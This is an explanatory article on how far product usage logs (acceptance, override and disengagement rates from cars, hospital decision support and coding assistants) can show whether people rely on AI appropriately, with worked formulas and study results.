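# Judging from usage data whether people rely on AI appropriately

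## What usage data record and why they are read as evidence of reliance

Many products that use artificial intelligence (AI) record what people do with them. A car records when the driver switches on automated lane keeping and when the driver takes back the wheel. A hospital's record system stores whether a doctor followed computer-generated advice, and a code editor counts the suggestions a programmer kept. Companies, hospitals and regulators use these data to judge, among other things, whether people rely on the AI. People rely on AI when they act on its output or leave a task to it instead of doing or checking the work themselves.

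It is harder to judge whether people rely on the AI when they should and refuse it when they should not. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, gives managers a list of questions about their teams, with metrics to answer each. For "Do developers trust Copilot's output?" the metric is the trend in the acceptance rate, the share of outputs shown that users accept. GitHub adds that a steady number of daily users with a rising acceptance rate indicates growing trust and value. That may be right if the suggestions have improved, but the rate would also rise if programmers had grown tired of reading suggestions before accepting them, and the manager's dashboard would look the same in both cases.

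### Three kinds of record

Opt-in records show who switched on an optional feature, and for how long or how far. The opt-in rate is the share of people, sessions or miles in which the feature is on. Acceptance and override records show what people did with individual outputs. The override rate is the share of recommendations or alerts that users do not follow. Disengagement records mark the end of a stretch of automated operation, whether the user or the system ended it.

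A car with an automated lane keeping system produces both opt-in and disengagement records. Under Regulation No. 157 of UNECE, the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules many countries apply, the car must record each activation of the system and each deactivation by the driver, including whether the driver used the dedicated button, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. It must also record each time the system demands that the driver take over, with a cause from a fixed list, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unbuckled driver. Every entry includes the date, the time to within a second and the software version.

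These are minimum requirements, and they include no field for the driver's motive. A driver may pull the wheel because the car is drifting towards a lorry or because the exit for home is coming up, and either way the entry is a steering override. The requirements also omit the stretches of road where the system was available but the driver left it off, which are needed to calculate a meaningful opt-in rate.

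In hospitals, usage data typically concern clinical decision support, software that examines a patient's data and shows advice to the doctor. HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, specifies how a hospital's record system can display this advice on a "card" and report what the doctor did with it. The report contains the card's identifier, the time, and one of two outcomes, "accepted" or "overridden". For an acceptance, it lists the suggestions the doctor took up. For an override, it may include a reason, either picked from a menu ("Patient refused" is one of HL7's examples) or typed in, but the doctor can dismiss the card without giving one. No field records whether the advice was right for the patient. If the doctor never touches the card, the record system sends no report, partly because the doctor may still come back to it. An acceptance rate computed only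 from these reports therefore leaves out all the advice on cards that doctors never touched.

In the code editor, GitHub Copilot suggests code as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. GitHub counts the suggestions shown and the suggestions accepted. Most of the figures come from telemetry, the automatic reports that the editor sends to its maker, so they only partly cover programmers who have turned telemetry off, and they exclude conversations with Copilot on GitHub's website or mobile app. GitHub also leaves out of its suggestion-based metrics the edits that Copilot makes directly in files when it works as an agent. The count of accepted suggestions doesn't show what happens to the code afterwards. Swarmia's *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, warns that an engineer could accept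 200 lines from Copilot while making a 10-line change.

### Reliance, reliability and trust

A system's reliability is how often its output is correct, or good enough for the purpose, on a stated kind of case, while reliance is something people do. Appropriate reliance means relying when that is the better choice, given what the user could know, the consequences of an error and the effort of checking. Over-reliance is relying when one should have checked or refused, and under-reliance is refusing or checking when one should have relied. A doctor who accepts a suggested dose of a dangerous drug without looking it up, which would have taken ten seconds, over-relies even if the dose turns out to be correct. A programmer who rewrites by hand every routine line that the assistant reliably gets right under-relies.

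Many researchers use a shorter definition. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, says that appropriate reliance happens when users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. This is easier to measure, but a sensible decision can count as inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong.

GitHub's question was about trust, which is different from reliance. *Trust in Automation*, a much-cited review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See connect this attitude to reliance, which is a behaviour, with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often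 prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). Reliance is further influenced by whether people want to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risk or find out what the system can do (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*). A rising acceptance rate is therefore direct evidence about behaviour, but it is evidence about trust only if these other influences have not changed.

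The terms over-reliance and under-reliance have older counterparts in research on aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. They defined use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse was over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse was neglect or underuse, and they attributed much of it to false alarms. Abuse was the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for its effect on human performance.

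Of these four, only use can be read directly from a log, because the others also require a judgement. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. A usage log from those hours would have shown the crew steadily using the system, as on any uneventful crossing. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which counts as a failure only because the controllers offered benefits. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) state explicitly that ignoring an aid is disuse when relying on it would have maximised gains or minimised losses, and that relying on it is misuse when ignoring it would have done so.

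### The case for usage data

There are still good reasons to want to judge reliance from logs. They cost little to collect because the product records them anyway and nobody has to recruit participants. They also cover far more behaviour than an experiment can. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) reported that the autonomous test vehicles covered by one year's disengagement reports had driven more than 9 million miles on public roads.

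Laboratory research seems limited compared with usage data. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. Twenty of them used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A novice judging a made-up case may behave quite differently from a doctor treating a real patient. Most experiments also offer a single piece of advice to accept or reject, whereas people use language models through rounds of prompting and revision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard experimental measures don't work for these exchanges because the model's influence builds up over the conversation. Product logs can record these rounds over months, which is long enough for habits to form.

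Surveys have a different weakness, since they collect what people say they would do. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard and asked afterwards how willing they would be to rely on it for later decisions. They call this willingness "intended reliance" and treat it as distinct from actual reliance, which comes later.

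The best argument for usage data is that users suffer the consequences of relying on a system too much or too little. A programmer who accepts bad code has to repair it later. A driver who leaves lane keeping on while the car wanders risks a crash, and one who keeps switching it off loses the comfort it provides. Users also see the system's output on their own work every day, which no outside evaluator does. If experienced users who are free to refuse the output keep accepting it, they probably know something about the system's worth. But the argument holds only if users notice the errors and suffer the consequences themselves, and either condition can fail. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' examples of over-reliance is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security vulnerability. Such code may run well for years, and when someone exploits the vulnerability, the damage may fall on customers.

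### The basic difficulty

The log holds the choice. It seldom holds whether the output was right, or why the user chose as they did.

Passi and colleagues sort the possibilities into a table with four boxes:

| | User accepts output | User rejects output |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is correct | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| AI output is incorrect | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

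An acceptance log shows how many AI outputs people accepted and how many they rejected, but not which outputs were correct. Finding that out usually requires expert review or a long wait for the outcome. Without that information, nobody can compute over-reliance or under-reliance, even if they are defined simply as accepting incorrect outputs and rejecting correct ones. Figliè and colleagues note that researchers also haven't agreed on a single right acceptance rate, so there is no standard figure to compare the log against.

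An acceptance may not even be reliance. If a doctor has already settled on a drug and the card then recommends the same one, clicking "accept" shows only that they agreed. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this problem for experiments that measure only agreement with the AI. The usual remedy, they write, is to ask for the person's own answer first and count how often the advice changes it. Ordinary product logs rarely contain that first answer. They also show little about how much someone relies on the system. Lee and See describe reliance as a graded process that researchers treat as on or off for convenience. A driver whose hands hover over the wheel relies less on driving automation than one who is looking out of the side window, but the log records the same activation for both.

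Experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe show how misleading a choice can be when the reasons for it are unknown. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. After each decision they saw the verdict of an automated detector. At the end they could earn a 50-cent coupon for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers, and anyone who saw only those choices would conclude that the detector was poor.

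Distrust explains only part of it. When students in one of the experiments wrote down their reasons, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. In a related experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they decided. They were then more likely to go wrong by following it than by ignoring it, whether the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The timing of the advice may therefore have mattered more than its accuracy.

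Regulators of self-driving cars have met the same problem. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving, after commenters complained that the old reports risked filling up with routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

### How voluntary the use is

A user's choice is informative about reliance only to the extent that the user could have chosen otherwise, and this freedom varies. Under UNECE's rules, drivers are largely free to choose whether to use the lane keeping system, because it is off whenever they start the engine and only a deliberate action can switch it on.

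Even when use is voluntary, a single choice can produce a lot of logged use. Dzindolet and colleagues recount a study in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control, and one subsystem failed from time to time. They rarely changed their setting within a session, even after a failure. Two hours of recorded automation may therefore reflect one decision made in the first minute. Some users may not realise they have a decision to make. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failure to recognise that both automated and manual options are available among the causes of misuse and disuse.

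Further along the scale, the product or the employer acts first, and the user would have to undo the action. GitHub separates "active" users of Copilot's code review, who asked for a review or applied a suggestion, from "passive" users, whose work Copilot reviewed because someone had set up automatic reviews. But when GitHub sorts programmers into stages of adoption, it counts automatic assignment as use of the feature, just as it counts a request. On that wording, a programmer could reach the "Agent first" stage without ever asking an agent for anything. HL7's standard even provides for "system actions", which the hospital's software may apply without showing them to the doctor.

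When an employer requires staff to use an AI tool, the opt-in rate mostly measures compliance with the employer. The rates at which staff accept or override the tool's output may still provide some evidence of reliance, if the mandate only requires them to open the tool and leaves them free to reject what it produces.

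## Choosing the standard that usage is judged against

Suppose the doctors in a hospital follow 87% of a system's recommendations. Whether that is too many depends on what they should have done with each one, and there are two common standards for deciding this. Under the outcome standard, the short definition that many researchers use, people should accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Under the decision standard, they should make whichever choice has the better expected result, given what they could know at the time. The same choice can meet one standard and fail the other, so judging whether a usage rate is good or bad requires choosing a standard first.

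### Judging by outcomes

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the outcome standard a precise form. They ask for a person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let the person revise. Two ratios describe the cases in which the two answers differ:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right.
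- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A high score on only one means little, as the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews chosen for the test. Those who saw only the AI's verdict scored 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong, so they seem to have mostly kept their own answers whether or not the advice was good. The researchers, however, took the 72% as a sign that people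 could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their switching rates were 39% and 31%, which is modest evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

Nobody can compute either ratio from a product log that doesn't record the person's first answer. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 recommendations on yes-or-no questions and would have made the recommended choice unaided in 800 cases. In the other 200, the system is right 150 times and wrong 50 times. The first doctor switches to the system's answer in 60 of the 150 and 10 of the 50, for a relative AI reliance of 40% and a relative self-reliance of 80%. The second switches in 30 of the 150 and 40 of the 50, for 20% on both measures. Each doctor has followed 870 recommendations, so the log shows an acceptance rate of 87% for both.

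Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer, but only ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten scored the final decision against the AI's advice, regardless of the person's first answer. If the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the case counts as over-reliance under the second method but is excluded under the first.

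The outcome standard works well for comparing groups or periods. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed written cases with a simulated assistant. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when they had just reported high trust in it, and 8% when their trust was lower. At low trust they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These differences are hard to explain as luck.

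Problems arise when someone treats zero wrong acceptances as the target. The assistant in that study showed a confidence figure with each diagnosis, and its diagnoses were right exactly as often as the figures implied. A doctor who follows every diagnosis shown with 90% confidence will accept a wrong one about one time in ten. Each of those acceptances counts as over-reliance under the outcome standard, even if nothing about the patient distinguished the case from the others. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score is unattainable when errors have no pattern.

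*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that reliance should be judged by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, not by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. It gives the example of two loan applications with identical details, for which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, relying on the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the loan officer could not have told them apart. In a second example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it errs, the outcome standard counts that as a mistake.

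### Judging by decisions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a person choosing between their own answer and the AI's with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the same answers and facts, and knows how often each source is right on cases that look like the current one. Their expected score is the rational benchmark, and the share of disagreements in which they would side with the AI is the appropriate reliance level. The rational baseline, at the lower end, is the score from always following whichever source is better on average.

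Suppose users disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each right answer earns one point. Sixty of the questions are routine, and the AI is right on 90% of them. The other 40 have some visible peculiarity, and the AI is right on only 20% of those.

| Decision-maker | Follows AI in routine cases (of 60) | Follows AI in peculiar cases (of 40) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (rational baseline) | 60 | 40 | 62 |
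| Ideal decision-maker (rational benchmark) | 60 | 0 | 86 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 70 times | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Actual users, who follow the AI 70 times | 50 | 20 | 66 |
| Users who follow the AI 60 times, at random | 36 | 24 | 52.4 |

The actual users score 20 points below the benchmark. Six of those points are due to following the AI too often, because even a perfect choice of 70 cases would bring only 80 points. The other 14 are due to following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and express both as shares of the gap between baseline and benchmark:

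reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

R is the benchmark, R0 is the baseline, Rm is the best possible score at the users' own reliance level, and B is the users' score. The gap between R and R0 is 24 points. The reliance loss is 25% of that gap, and the discrimination loss is 58%.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone reading a dashboard, because it shows that a usage rate can be right even when the decisions behind it are poor. The users in that row follow the AI in exactly 60% of disagreements, which is the appropriate reliance level, but they would have done better by following it every time.

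The same split changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved results, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would hardly have helped.

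In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, an AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews that the ideal decision-maker did almost no better than someone who always followed it.

Like the two ratios, the framework requires knowing the user's own answer and the correct answer in each case. It also assumes that the final decision is either the user's answer or the AI's, which doesn't fit a programmer who accepts a suggestion and rewrites half of it. And it leaves out checking the output before deciding, which most users can do.

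### When checking pays

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates three things a person can do with a task: solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and verify it. The choice between the last two comes down to four quantities. Let p be the system's reliability on this kind of case, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, c the cost of a check, and d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. Accepting unchecked costs (1 − p)·L on average. Checking costs c, plus (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L for the errors that slip through. Checking therefore pays when

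c < (1 − p) · L · d

Say an uncaught error costs 100 minutes, a check takes half a minute, and a check always finds the error. If the system is right 99% of the time, each check saves one minute on average and is worth making. If it is right 99.9% of the time, each check saves 0.1 minute and wastes the rest of the half-minute. The break-even point is 99.5%. For the more reliable system, a user who accepts every output unread is relying appropriately, and a colleague who reads everything is under-relying. The quality of the check matters as well. If it finds only 40% of errors, it saves 0.4 minute even at 99% reliability, and is no longer worth making. (L should leave out whatever it would cost to repair an error once found, since checking doesn't save that.)

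Reliability also has a lower limit, below which the output isn't worth checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares ignoring, verifying and trusting an AI's answer, and finds that verifying is best only when reliability lies between c/V and 1 − c/D, where c is the time a check takes, V is the value of a right answer and D is the damage from acting on a wrong one. If a check takes half a minute, a right answer is worth 10 minutes and acting on a wrong one does 100 minutes of damage, that range runs from 5% to 99.5%. The range narrows as checks take longer, and disappears when a check takes more than about nine minutes. A sensible user then either trusts the answer or ignores it.

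People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it is missed. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, this worker should not check at all. Above it, checking time should rise with the logarithm of the error rate, to about 12 minutes at 10%. As the AI improves, the worker should spend less time checking, and the share of outputs with an uncaught error stays at 0.85% until checking stops. A log in which checking time falls month after month may therefore reflect either growing carelessness or a sensible response to an improving system.

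When a task has many steps, careful supervision can include leaving some of them unchecked. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate the best times for a person to inspect an AI agent's work, weighing the time each inspection takes against the time needed to trace an error and redo everything after it. In their example of a five-step task, a person who has confirmed step 3 does best to skip checking step 4 and check again after step 5. In a test with 48 people, inspections scheduled this way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single inspection at the end.

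Aviation researchers had a similar argument about "complacency", the charge that pilots stop watching automation that usually works. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that the word is used to blame operators for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Researchers have to say how often pilots should have looked before calling them complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It sets out the best way to divide attention, then calculates a penalty for how participants actually divided it.

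### What the user could know

The obvious objection to the checking rule, which Lijo takes seriously, is that users don't know the error rate, p. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, the worker in his example would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. For the half-minute check above, where the break-even error rate is 0.5%, the number rises to 598. Few users check anywhere near that many drafts before they stop checking.

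The decision standard still works despite this, because it requires only a good bet, which takes less evidence than certifying the error rate. Someone who starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect a rate of 0.5% after 198 correct outputs in a row. Published tests or colleagues' experience can reduce the number of outputs a user needs to check. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's benchmark results and updating the estimate with each success or failure the user sees. Early checks also teach the user about the system, so a new user has reason to check more than the rule implies.

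Some mistakes about p also waste more time than others. In Lijo's model, a user who believes the system is ten times more reliable than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses about 7, so a user in doubt should lean towards checking.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should judge a decision against the information people were given. Taking an umbrella because rain was forecast is not a bad decision just because the day stays dry. They examined 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions and found that only ten had given participants enough information to work out the best choice. Analysts of company logs can make the same mistake. To say that a user should have rejected an output, they need to know what was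 on the user's screen at the time, including any confidence figure or source.

How much the standard should assume the user knows is partly a matter of judgement. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. The user might know the system's overall record. They might also know where it tends to fail, as experienced photographers know that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow. Or they might know that its positive findings are almost always right and examine only the negative ones. The more the standard assumes the user knows, the more demanding it becomes. A fair standard assumes the user knows whatever they could have found out with reasonable effort, so a doctor who skips a ten-second look-up of a dangerous dose is not excused for not knowing.

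If the information available to them is false, sensible users will do badly through no fault of their own. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review a series of business briefs, with nine figures to check in each. When he told the model the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. If a company misstates a product's reliability and its customers respond in the same way, the company is at fault.

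Some people seem to apply something like this rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, a quarter of participants decided whether to verify an answer based on the consequences they expected from an error. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical.

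### Severe errors and conflicting aims

A single figure for L can obscure the errors that matter most. In the earlier example, the system is right 99.9% of the time. If one in a hundred of its errors causes a loss of 100,000 minutes, about 70 days, instead of 100, the average loss per output is 1.1 minutes, nearly all of it from the severe errors. The half-minute check then becomes worthwhile again, provided it can find severe errors. If it catches only the ordinary ones, it still saves just 0.1 minute per output.

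Users can hardly learn about such errors from experience. After 1,000 outputs, a user of this system has a 99% chance of having encountered no severe errors. Only someone who sees many users' outcomes, such as the maker or a regulator, is likely to know about them. If nobody warns users, those who accept every output are relying on the system appropriately, given what they know, but far too many outputs go unchecked.

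The rule also assumes that the system's definition of a right answer matches the user's. Schemmer and colleagues mention financial advisers who steer clients towards the products that earn the adviser the largest bonus, and point out that the designer of an AI with such aims has no incentive to help people question its advice. The mismatch can also arise without bad intent. A system may correctly identify the drug most likely to prolong a patient's life, while the patient prefers one with milder side effects. A doctor who overrides the recommendation is then under-relying by the outcome standard. The decision standard gives sensible results only if p is the chance that the output serves the aims of the people the decision is for. Generated text or designs may have no fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that the same output can have different value for different groups of users.

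People who agree on what is right may still bear different losses when something goes wrong. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who weigh their effort against their own rewards and penalties, which differ from the employer's. A worker with no bias or false belief can gain from handing a task to the AI with little or no checking, even though the employer loses. Suppose an uncaught error in a program wastes 100 minutes of the company's time, but only 20 of those fall on the programmer who let it through. If the AI is 99% reliable, a half-minute check saves the company one minute on average and the programmer 0.2 minute. A programmer who skips the check is relying appropriately given his own losses but over-relying given the company's, so anyone who judges his acceptance rate has to say whose losses count.

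Small differences between workers can produce large differences in the log. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a slight change in a worker's ability to find errors can change the best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them. Two programmers with opposite usage records may be almost equally skilled, and both may be choosing sensibly for themselves. The company can change that choice by making checks quicker. If a check took the programmer in the example 0.1 minute instead of half a minute, it would be worth his while.

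## What acceptance and override rates can and cannot show

Under either standard, an analyst needs to know what users did with the right outputs and what they did with the wrong ones. An acceptance rate lumps the two together. Call the acceptance rate A, and let p again be the system's reliability. Let a1 be the right-acceptance rate, the share of right outputs that users accepted, and a0 the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accepted. Then

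A = p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0

The log gives A, and testing the system on similar cases may give p. That leaves one equation with two unknowns. If every output is either accepted or overridden, the override rate is 1 − A, so reporting it too adds no information.

### What the rate leaves open

Some values of a0 and a1 are still impossible. Once users have accepted every right output, any further acceptances must be of wrong ones, which sets a minimum for a0. The wrong outputs they accepted also cannot outnumber all the outputs they accepted, which sets a maximum. The same reasoning applies to a1:

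max(0, (A − p)/(1 − p)) ≤ a0 ≤ min(1, A/(1 − p))

max(0, (A − (1 − p))/p) ≤ a1 ≤ min(1, A/p)

In an invented log of 10,000 suggestions, 9,000 were right (90% reliability) and users accepted 8,800 (an 88% acceptance rate). Three very different groups of users could have produced this log. The last column gives each group's discrimination, a1 minus a0, which measures how much acceptance depends on whether the suggestion is right.

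| Users | Right suggestions accepted (of 9,000) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 1,000) | a1 | a0 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 8,800 | 0 | 97.8% | 0% | 97.8 points |
| Random | 7,920 | 880 | 88% | 88% | 0 points |
| Misled | 7,800 | 1,000 | 86.7% | 100% | −13.3 points |

The selective users reject every error and only 200 good suggestions. The random users do no better than chance at telling good suggestions from errors. The misled users accept every error and reject only good suggestions, which could happen if the system's errors look more conventional than some of its best suggestions.

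The bounds place a1 fairly precisely, between 86.7% and 97.8%, but a0 could be anything from 0 to 100%. The bounds leave a0 this open whenever the acceptance rate lies between 1 − p and p, here between 10% and 90%. That interval is wider for more reliable systems, because their few wrong outputs hardly affect the total. So for a reliable system, we can learn a lot from the acceptance rate about how users treat right outputs, but almost nothing about how they treat wrong ones.

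Political scientists have the same problem with secret ballots. They may know what share of a precinct's voters are black and what share of its votes went to Donald Trump, but not how its black voters voted. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) explains that Duncan and Davis published bounds for this case in 1953. The bounds need no assumptions about how people behave, but they are usually wide.

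### When the rate matches the AI's accuracy

All three groups accept 88% of the advice from a system that is right 90% of the time, so an acceptance rate close to the system's accuracy does not show that people are relying on it appropriately. Real data can show the same close match. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw the AI's overall verdict, its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, and an explanation of each. This group accepted 74.1% of the overall verdicts, almost exactly the AI's accuracy. But they accepted 64.6% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 77.4% of the right ones, and ended up with the right answer on only 66.9% of the listings, below the 75% they would have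 reached by accepting every overall verdict.

People who saw only the overall verdict accepted 64.9%. With the fuller display, people mainly became more willing to agree, as their discrimination was 12.8 points, compared with 11.6 with the simple display. Anyone who looked only at the two acceptance rates and the AI's accuracy might wrongly conclude that the fuller display had taught people when to rely on the AI.

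Professionals with similar override rates can differ greatly in how well they override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. Because cases reach the judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have followed if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. When they overrode the algorithm, 10% of the judges did better than it would have and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. Yet the judges who beat the algorithm and those who didn't overrode it at similar rates, at similar levels of predicted risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have made better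 use of information that the algorithm lacked.

The override rate is sometimes a useful warning. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires. But the researchers could discover this only because they had data on how the hires turned out.

### When the rate alone is enough

If the acceptance rate is well above the reliability, users must have accepted some wrong outputs. Had they accepted 9,600 of the 10,000 suggestions when 9,000 were right, they would have accepted at least 600 wrong ones. This minimum depends heavily on the reliability, p. With 8,800 acceptances, it is zero if 9,000 suggestions were right, but 300 if only 8,500 were. A reliability figure from the maker's own test, run on easier cases than users meet, can therefore be high enough to bring the calculated minimum to zero.

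Figliè and colleagues list an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one criterion for over-reliance. This criterion can miss over-reliance and can also flag reasonable reliance. It does not flag the misled users, whose acceptance rate was 88%. But it does flag users who accept every output of a system that is right 99.9% of the time, even when checking the outputs would not be worth the effort.

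A very high override rate can also show that users override too often, at least for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one. If users override more than twice as many answers as the AI gets wrong, most of the answers they override must be right, and they would have made fewer errors by accepting everything. In the invented log, this applies above 2,000 overrides.

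### Amount and quality of reliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain how acceptance translates into right and wrong decisions. They separate the quantity of reliance, which is the acceptance rate, from its quality, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong. In yes-or-no decisions, a person ends up right by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

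final accuracy = p·a1 + (1 − p)·(1 − a0)

For a given p, the quantity of reliance sets the range of possible final accuracy, and the quality of reliance determines where in that range people end up. When the acceptance rate is between 1 − p and p, the range is the acceptance rate plus or minus the AI's error rate. If the suggestions in the invented log were answers to yes-or-no questions, final accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. The selective users would reach 98%, the random users 80.4% and the misled users 78%.

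Perfect accuracy requires an acceptance rate equal to the AI's accuracy, which may be why people take a match between the two as a good sign. It is a poor target for users who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Their expected accuracy is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A

which rises steadily with A as long as the AI is right more than half the time. Such users, like the ones in the earlier example who followed the AI at random, would do best to accept everything.

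The formula also means that decisions can improve without better judgement. If the random users start accepting everything, their accuracy rises from 80.4% to 90%, and a company might wrongly credit a training course or a new explanation feature. Judgement can also differ between groups with the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical groups working with an AI that is right 70% of the time. One accepts only 30% of the advice, all of it right. The other accepts 90% and overrides only right advice. Both groups end up with 60% accuracy, but the first needs to accept more advice and the second needs to get better at spotting errors.

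In small samples, lucky choices can look like skill. For example, if the AI is right on seven of ten questions and a person accepts seven of its answers at random, the person has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

If a company can measure final accuracy, it has a second equation and can solve for both unknowns. The share of all outputs that were right and accepted is

p·a1 = (A + p + final accuracy − 1)/2

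For the random users, this gives (0.88 + 0.90 + 0.804 − 1)/2 = 0.792, or 7,920 suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues used this method to work out what participants had done in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, and applied the same breakdown to their own experiment on explanations. Dividing their results by the number of right and wrong recommendations gives the rates in the first two rows below.

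| Experiment | AI accuracy | Acceptance rate | a1 | a0 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, static explanations | 67.4% | 85.9% | 85% | 87% | −2 points |
| Schoeffer and colleagues, no explanations | 57.1% | 59.6% | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, overall verdict only | 75% | 64.9% | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, fullest display | 75% | 74.1% | 77% | 65% | 13 points |

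In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the acceptance rate alone would have indicated a problem. Participants accepted 85.9% of the recommendations, but only 67.4% were correct, so they must have accepted at least 57% of the wrong ones, and they actually accepted 87% of them.

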